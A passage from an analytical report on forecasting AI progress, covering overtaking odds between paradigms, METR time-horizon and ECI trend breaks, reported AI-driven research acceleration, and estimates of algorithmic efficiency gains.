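| Volatility estimated from the same five changes (Student tails) | 32% | 62% | 75% |
| Autocorrelation of 0.63 | 34% | 60% | 72% |
| Both drifts known exactly | 28% | 68% | 90% |

A challenger that improves twice as fast as its rival every year has a projected 3.2-fold lead after five years and a 100-fold lead after ten. The odds are still modest, mainly because the standard deviation at five years is 3.54 in natural logarithms, a factor of 34, which is much larger than the 3.2-fold lead. Half of the five-year variance comes from future shocks and half from uncertainty about the two slopes. At ten years, uncertainty about the slopes accounts for two thirds of the variance.

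Forecasting further ahead can raise the probability in the first row, but never above 92%. The expected lead grows in proportion to time, but eventually the error from the slopes does too. The remaining 8% is the chance that the challenger's trend only looks steeper because of noise in the five changes.

Measuring more often does not reduce the uncertainty in the estimated drift either. The estimate depends only on the first and last points of a record, so quarterly figures leave it exactly as uncertain as annual figures from the same five years, and only a record covering more years would make it more precise. Quarterly figures do give twenty changes instead of five, which makes the volatility estimate more precise and removes most of the Student correction.

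The volatilities in this example may also be too low. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relation between speed and volatility would give a volatility of about 0.85 for a technology improving 3-fold a year and 1.4 for one improving 6-fold, although few of their 53 technologies improved at close to those rates. With those values, the five-year chance drops to 59% and the ten-year chance to 70%.

### Shocks in common

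The calculation so far assumes that shocks to the two paradigms are independent, which is hard to believe for AI. In *Wright meets Markowitz*, a study of how to divide investment between competing technologies, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017) note that shocks to two technologies may be correlated because the same innovation lowers the cost of both. Models from rival AI paradigms are trained on much the same text and run on the same kinds of chips, and the same researchers often work on them. Methods also spread from one paradigm to another. Developers worked out reinforcement learning for reasoning on transformers and then applied it to hybrids, and better filtering of training data helps almost any design.

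Cheaper chips have a less direct effect. If the measure is the number of operations, they don't change it immediately, but they let developers run more experiments and so find more improvements in both paradigms over time.

With a correlation of ρ between the shocks, the variance becomes

(K₁² + K₂² − 2ρK₁K₂)(τ + τ²/m),

where K₁ and K₂ are the two volatilities. At ρ = 0.8 the first bracket drops from 1.25 to 0.45. The challenger's chance of being ahead after five years rises from 63% to about 71%, and after ten years from 78% to 90%. After two years it falls from 31% to 21%, because a challenger that is still behind now has less chance of a lucky leap.

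The errors in the two slopes cancel only if the records cover the same years, and a shared shock cancels fully only if it moves both paradigms equally far. Here the challenger is twice as volatile as the incumbent, so even perfect correlation would leave a fifth of the variance.

If the paradigms compete for the same people, the correlation may even be negative, and a value of −0.5 would lower the five-year figure to 61%. Five pairs of yearly changes are too few to estimate the correlation reliably. With that many pairs, it must reach about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so even a measured value of 0.8 could easily be chance. In practice, the forecaster has to assume a value and show how much the answer depends on it.

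### Short records and lucky survivors

A new paradigm has no record. The method needs at least four yearly changes, which the transformer, introduced in 2017, did not have until 2021, when transformers already dominated language modelling. Reasoning models, counted from o1-preview, will reach that point in September 2028. A forecaster could use the drift and volatility of earlier paradigms, but would then be guessing that the new one will resemble them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) recommends a range of quantitative models for forecasting the growth of the current paradigm, but calls predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible".

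Existing records also contain few data points. According to *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), even the benchmarks with the most broken records had only about 15 improvements. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores puts LLaMA-13B, a Meta model from 2023, at 99.9, with a range from 90.0 to 106.3. That range is about a third of the distance from LLaMA-13B to GPT-5, which scores 150. Such measurement errors make a paradigm look more volatile than it is. Unlike real shocks, they don't accumulate, so treating them as shocks makes the error bars on long-range forecasts too wide.

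Selection shifts the odds in the opposite direction. By 2023 researchers had proposed dozens of replacements for standard attention, but most of the long records available today are for the few that developers kept improving, and those few include the ones that got lucky.

This effect alone can be large enough to produce the invented contest. Suppose ten independent challengers all truly improve 3-fold a year, no faster than the incumbent, each with a volatility of 1.0. Over five yearly changes, the best-looking of the ten will on average appear to improve about 6-fold a year. A forecaster who picked that one and ran the formula would report a 78% chance that it will be ahead in ten years, although its true drift gives it no advantage. To correct for this, the forecaster can start from the average rate of all the challengers, including the abandoned ones, and move towards the survivor's own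 rate only as its record lengthens. That requires data on abandoned paradigms, which hardly anyone keeps measuring.

### When the leader gets the money

The formula treats each paradigm's drift as fixed. In AI, the drift probably depends on which paradigm is ahead, because the leader attracts money, researchers and better tools, which make it improve faster.

Researchers do crowd into a popular paradigm. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 5 papers on large language models at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In 2024 the topic overtook reinforcement learning as the most common across the conferences studied. Paper counts don't show whether researchers switched because others did or because the results were better, but the effect on a neglected rival is the same either way.

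The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled such feedback in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more useful with every customer it gains. At first people choose what they naturally prefer, so A's lead in customers goes up and down like a tally of coin tosses. If either technology's lead becomes large enough, even customers who naturally prefer the other one choose it, and from then on everybody does. If this happens at a lead of ten customers, the market locks in after a hundred customers on average. A and B are equally likely to win, and an observer who knew everyone's preferences but not their order of arrival could not have predicted which would.

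A later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations can make lock-in worse. In AI, programmers who expect transformers to keep winning will write their software for transformers.

If AI behaves like this, the distribution of the future gap would have two peaks, one for each winner, with little probability in between, rather than the single peak of a bell curve. A small shock could decide the winner if it came early, but would change nothing if it came five years later.

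Chips add to the feedback. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and she argues that such lotteries have made good ideas look like failures. Today's AI chips are exceptionally good at large matrix multiplications, as a post on SIGARCH's computer architecture blog notes, and a design that relies on something else is unlikely to succeed. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as a possible example. Text diffusion models refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it token by token, and they might prove better in the long run but lack efficient hardware. Slow past improvement in text diffusion may therefore reflect the chips more than the idea, and extrapolating it would be a mistake if someone built a chip suited to these models.

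A challenger's drift can also depend on how large a market its backers expect. In one example, Way and colleagues compare two technologies that start with the same cost and experience, but one's cost falls faster with experience and slightly more erratically. A cautious investor does best to put most of the money into the steadier technology if future demand is below about four times what each technology has already produced. Above that threshold, the best choice switches abruptly to the one that improves faster.

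Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) predicts that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If scaling stalls, the essay expects them to try existing proposals, and a successful one to continue from where language models stopped. On that view, a challenger's modest record reveals little about its prospects, because nobody has yet spent much money on it. The spread of hybrids is some evidence against strong lock-in to the current paradigm, since developers replaced most of the attention layers in several large models while scaling was still working. But they did it layer by layer inside an existing design, which is much less risky than starting again with text diffusion.

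Lock-in also means that a forecaster should estimate the chance that the challenger takes the lead at some point by a given date, whereas the formula gives the chance that it is ahead on that date. A paradigm that takes the lead in year three and loses it in year four counts as behind in year five, even though its brief lead may have been enough to attract investment. The chance of having led at some point is always at least as high. In the invented contest, with independent shocks and the lead checked continuously, it is 42% within two years, 75% within five and 87% within ten, compared with 31%, 63% and 78% for being ahead on the date. Two forecasters could therefore differ by 12 points at five years only because they are estimating different probabilities.

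### Has anyone calculated such odds for AI?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published probabilities, calculated this way, that one AI paradigm will overtake another. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, covers Farmer and Lafond's method and describes a study that used AI as a test case. That study forecast the number of AI patents, which doesn't measure which kind of AI works better. The closest attempt is *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. Its model predicted new benchmark records better than assuming no further improvement, but it forecast one benchmark at a time and did not compare paradigms.

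The published odds come from human judgement. In a copy of Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stored in October 2025, 19 forecasters put the chance for 1 January 2027 at 98%. Manifold's market *Is attention all you need?* covers nearly the same question for "Transformer-like" models and the same date, and it stood at 64% in April 2026.

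## How well have smooth trends predicted AI progress?

Forecasters have extrapolated overall AI progress much more often than the progress of single paradigms. Their record still matters for comparing paradigms because the overtaking formula assumes that drift stays constant. Two broad measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now have several years of data. On a suitable scale, each followed a straight line for a while, then became steeper in 2024.

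### The doubling time of the time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its staff collected tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to do most of them while being timed. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. A model's time horizon is the human working time at which its curve passes 50%. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best model doubled about every seven months.

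In January 2026, METR revised its estimates. It expanded its task collection from 170 to 228, increased the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and remeasured 14 models. The table gives the old and new doubling times. The last two columns are calculated from the new doubling times. The projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 293 minutes in November 2025 and runs to the end of 2026.

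| Models since | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Growth per year | Projected horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 41 hours |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 113 hours |

The seven-month figure barely changed, partly because METR kept its old measurements for models from before 2023, but the recent trend became much faster. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models hadn't changed, and most of the difference came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The slope of the trend therefore includes measurement error that is unrelated to how erratically AI improves.

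The choice of starting year matters even more. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts on other technologies favoured using the whole record, and doing so here gives the lowest of the three projections.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the time horizon of the best model at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which is roughly what the trend since 2024 implies.

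The miss may have been smaller than it looked. Opus 4.6 had covered half the distance to her median with more than ten months to go, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. METR staff publicly urged caution about the estimate, according to Understanding AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the model was slightly above the trend line for tasks it completes half the time, and on or slightly below it for tasks it completes 80% of the time.

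Cotra also considered evidence besides the 12 hours. The collection she looked at had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her revision seems to be in the right direction, but the evidence for the new number is not much stronger than the evidence for the old one.

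It may be impossible to score either forecast. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model in that range. The Decoder reports that the tasks could still separate a much more capable model from the rest, but that the readings are too unstable for precise comparison or extrapolation. METR had added no newer model to its log by August, and its data file still used the same collection on 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Mythos Preview had probably passed the low end of Cotra's range by May, but these tasks can't reliably measure whether December's best model has a time horizon of 24 hours or 100.

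METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take months require people to work together, so different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the existing trend is misleading. He reports that the length of real research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Those tasks are messier than METR's, so his evidence limits what one can infer from the trend but doesn't show that the trend itself failed.

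### The break in the ECI

The ECI draws on more than one collection of tasks. To test whether scores on it had started rising faster, Epoch AI looked at 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted the 17 record-setting scores with a single straight line and with two lines that met at a break. Of the 5,000 break dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterward.

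Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, AIC and BIC. Two lines scored better on both, by odds of roughly 13 to 1 under AIC and 6 to 1 under BIC. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, two lines scored better 90% of the time under AIC and about 80% under BIC. For 17 data points, that is fairly strong evidence of some acceleration, but the size and date of the acceleration are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

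Progress can also accelerate gradually, without a sharp break. The first analysis did not test a curve that steepens gradually, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas, y is the metric and t is the time in years.

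| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | separate a and b for reasoning models and all others | a jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break | a break at a date the software picks |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
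| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | acceleration set by the power p |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | growth at a compounding rate |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | an infinite value at date t₀ |

For the time horizon, which enters as a logarithm, the "exponential" curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, as the formula with an extra parameter did on Nagy and colleagues' cost data. Epoch AI therefore tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the first few observations, at least four or five, and measured its errors on later models. They then added one observation at a time, refitting and measuring again until the end of the record. They decided beforehand that the main score would be errors within six months of the cutoff. They prepared the data in four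 ways, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether dropping an observation would change which curve scored best.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting a separate line to reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on some metrics, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single line for all models forecast best. That may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, or because the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which was too little to detect a break.

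No choice of scoring can remove hindsight from this test. The people who chose which curves to include had seen the later data, even though the curves were fitted without it. By 2026 it was well known that reasoning models deserved their own trend line, but a forecaster in June 2024, when the ECI test begins, had no reasoning models to fit one to.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the non-reasoning line to June 2026 would have predicted a record of about 144. The actual record that month was 162.5, which the non-reasoning line would not have reached for nearly three more years. There was a fairly early warning, though. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were both inside the 90% band around that line on the day they were released, but three months later the full o1 scored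 142.7, above the band's upper limit of about 139.

### Did the new paradigm cause the break?

The dates seem to count against reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's best estimate for when it began is five months before o1-preview's release on 12 September 2024, and even the latest date in its interval, 19 August, is before the release. If reasoning models did cause the acceleration, it would be the clearest measured case of a new paradigm changing the slope of AI progress, and forecasters would have good reason to keep a separate trend for each paradigm.

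However, the early date could come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot represent a jump. On the day of o1-preview's release, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. A real jump in September could therefore appear in such a fit as a bend about half a year earlier. For the time horizon, the same method put the break in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, with a 40% speed-up.

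A harder problem is that non-reasoning models improved unevenly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus nearly a year later, was only 126.5. The non-reasoning record then rose quickly, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A line through the nine record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 rises by about 11 points a year, much closer to the 14 for reasoning models than to the 6 for non-reasoning models over the whole period, which averages a year of almost no progress with a year of fast progress. In METR's first measurements, too, a non-reasoning model kept up with a reasoning model. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, although the intervals overlap widely.

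The standstill may mean only that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, and its score is uncertain by several points either way. Even so, progress among ordinary models had apparently sped up before reasoning models took the lead. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between ordinary and reasoning models is not clean, because within a few months developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more compute when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Some of the "ordinary" models may have benefited from the extra reinforcement learning.

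The two slopes also cover different periods, since Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. A forecaster who used 14 and 6 as the drifts of two rival paradigms in an overtaking calculation would credit reasoning training with whatever else improved between 2023 and 2026, and would overstate how fast reasoning models were extending their lead. Reasoning models probably brought a jump, since o1 beat the best non-reasoning model of its time by more than 7 points, but the evidence that they also doubled the slope is weaker.

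The break may also be partly an artefact of what researchers measure. The three metrics that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Checkable answers make both benchmarking and reinforcement learning easier, so developers trained hardest on the kind of work these metrics measure. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of a real break than agreement between two unrelated measures would be. The WeirdML results are consistent with this explanation, but they come from a single benchmark with a short record. It is also unclear whether equal steps on either the ECI or the time-horizon scale mean equal progress.

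Or the acceleration may be real but temporary. When developers begin to use a new training method, they give it little compute and can increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and the developer increases it 40-fold a year while total compute grows 4-fold. Its share would then rise tenfold a year and reach 100% after two years. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute. If its faster growth caused the acceleration, progress would fall back towards the old rate, though the models would keep the gains they had made.

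By this argument, a slowdown should begin in 2026 or 2027, depending on how small the first budgets were. Public results up to the summer of 2026 show no clear sign of one. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, 21 months after o1-preview, which was slightly above the fitted line. No model had beaten that score by 13 August, when the line stood at 164.5 with a 90% interval from 161 to 170, so the top score was below the line but within the interval. If the slope of 14 points a year holds, Epoch AI's line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with an interval from 166 to 176.

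### Exponential, faster than exponential, or S-shaped

The same early data can support very different curves, which matter little for next year's forecast and a great deal for a distant one.

METR chose an exponential for its chart in 2025 because it fitted the data for models up to March of that year much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. With newer data included, the doubling time for the whole period is still 196 days, but a single exponential fits slightly worse than before, and the horizon has doubled more than twice as fast since 2024. An exponential with a break describes the record better, but it doesn't predict when the next break will come.

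Faster-than-exponential curves have gained support. Their advocates expect doubling times to keep shrinking, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks may need few new skills to continue for several months. Cotra adds that long projects often consist of many shorter ones. A year-long project is much easier to divide than an hour of debugging, so agents that can handle two-week tasks might manage some far larger projects by splitting the work among themselves. She doubts this would work fully, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

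If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. No real quantity can grow that way, so a forecaster who uses such a curve also has to say where it stops applying. The ECI gives only partial support so far to this pattern of shrinking doubling times. The record accelerated in 2024, but Epoch AI describes the advance among reasoning models since then as linear.

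An S-shaped curve starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. METR rejects this shape for the time horizon because growth has not slowed. It adds that fitting such a curve to early data is unstable, since tiny differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. To illustrate, these three made-up curves all start at one hour and grow at almost the same initial rate.

| When the exponential is at | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
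|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.2 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 91 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 91 hours | 500 hours |

At 10 hours the three differ by less than 10%, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of twelve, so the measurements are too imprecise to show whether a ceiling exists.

The later measurements rule out fits with low ceilings. The longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours in November 2025 to about 12 in February 2026 and apparently beyond 16 by May. A ceiling of 100 hours would still be compatible with all of these measurements. Readers could also easily mistake the limit of METR's task set for a ceiling in AI, because a model that already solves nearly every task cannot score much higher.

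A straight line fitted to the current paradigm's data on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable default for forecasting whether one paradigm will overtake another a year from now. Over five years, the choice of curve could easily affect the forecast more than all the volatility included in the formula.

### Signs of a second break

The steady ECI trend includes only publicly released models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and also saw results for unreleased models. METR published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the ECI. METR was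 confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

If the estimate is right, one developer's trend broke twice in about two years, the second time without any obvious change of paradigm. A forecaster would then have to allow the drift to change over time.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable ways of calculating the estimate gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR also warned that the index counts easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic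 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Here too, it is hard to tell a one-time jump from a change in slope. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Anthropic's chart to estimate a gain of about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so Cotra was not the only one whose forecast was too low.

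In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The difference was not statistically significant, and the company found no meaningful acceleration of its research as a whole. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. A month later, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities, but he gave no measurement that would contradict the October figures (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

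The two companies' results are closer than they first appear, because DeepMind's index rose 1.3 times as fast after April as before, and METR had said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true figure were near 1.3. A few months of data are not enough to distinguish a modest acceleration from none.

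## Does algorithmic progress come from many small gains or a few large ones?

The overtaking formula treats progress as a steady drift with yearly shocks around it. This suits a field where dozens of small improvements add up to a fairly regular total each year. But if most of the progress came from one or two inventions, the average past rate is a poor guide to the next five years, which may contain another such invention or none.

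Researchers compare algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old design needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 5×10²¹, the gain is 2. "Algorithm" here covers the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training), the balance between model size and amount of data, and in many studies the data itself.

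Developers use the same measure when they build models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer tests every proposed change on a series of increasingly large models and calculates how much compute the unchanged design would have needed to match each result. The developer keeps a change only if it reliably saves compute at every size. A gain at one size evidently doesn't guarantee the same gain at the next, and most historical estimates don't account for this.

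### Estimates that show smooth progress

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that learned its own visual features. Between 2012 and 2019 the requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, and five networks set records for the fewest operations.

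| Network | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.8 |

This pattern falls somewhere between many small gains and a few large ones, and each network combined several ideas. The total gain depends on how it is measured. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

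The choice of accuracy target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that, on the same kind of task, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure would mean a 250,000-fold improvement every year, which is not a plausible rate to extrapolate.

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted the formula

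error = A/(effective parameters)^α + B/(effective data)^β.

In this formula, better algorithms multiply the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data, and both multipliers grow exponentially over time. On this fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold.

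The smoothness of this trend is largely an assumption, since the formula allows only a constant rate. Ho and colleagues checked whether the rate had changed after various dates and found a marked difference only for 2017, but they had too little data to detect a modest change. They did not observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models in their dataset. They estimated that the transformer was worth 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. By that estimate, the most famous invention of the period supplied about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and many other improvements supplied the rest.

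The fit also has a statistical problem. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. A regression can then attribute to data gains that came from algorithms, or the reverse. Controlled experiments give an exponent β of about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is calculated by dividing by β, so it could be about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. His simulations also show that the bias can go in either direction.

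A newer estimate comes from the capability scores behind the ECI. In that 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k·log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so compute requirements fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year. The first two Llama generations gave rates of 5-fold and 4-fold, but the third gave 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1-fold (no progress at all) to 50-fold.

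In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He also explains that this rate looks suspicious because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

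### The small changes, tested one by one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component and what it replaced | What it does | Gain |
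|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, instead of after it | keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser, instead of the simpler SGD | adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, instead of sinusoidal | marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation, instead of GeLU | supplies the nonlinear step inside a layer | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | set how large the adjustments are over time | under 1.05 |

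The gains from separate changes also don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues changed four components back to early versions at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the results of changing each one separately gives 3.55. Over the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An old component looks especially bad among parts designed to work with its replacement. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Multiplying the gains from separate papers will therefore overstate total progress.

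Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies for some improvements that are hard to test on tiny models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gave a gain of about 2-fold, better data perhaps 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. Even with these included, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

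### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained three kinds of model at many sizes: LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with the early components. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can remove, they fitted these curves:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- retro transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here C is training compute. Ten times as much compute cuts the removable error by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a modern transformer. The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the improvements made after 2017 save about the same fraction of compute at any scale. The LSTM curve is flatter, so the transformer's advantage over it grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At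 2017 compute budgets, the extrapolated gain is about 77-fold.

For this reason the gain needs to be a function f(C) of compute rather than a single number. Let f(C) be how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a retro transformer trained with compute C. Setting the two errors equal and solving gives

f(C) = constant × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.33.

Ten times more compute thus roughly doubles the gain. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.33 is about 1.59. Algorithmic efficiency measured against LSTMs would therefore rise by about 59% a year, in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, even with no new inventions since 2017.

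The other change that depends on scale is in how developers split a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found it better to multiply both by about 3.2. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule barely reduces the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP, but cuts it by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3×10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. This assumes that developers followed the older rule before the newer one, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

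For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3×10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs, which breaks down as follows.

| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and all the small changes | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
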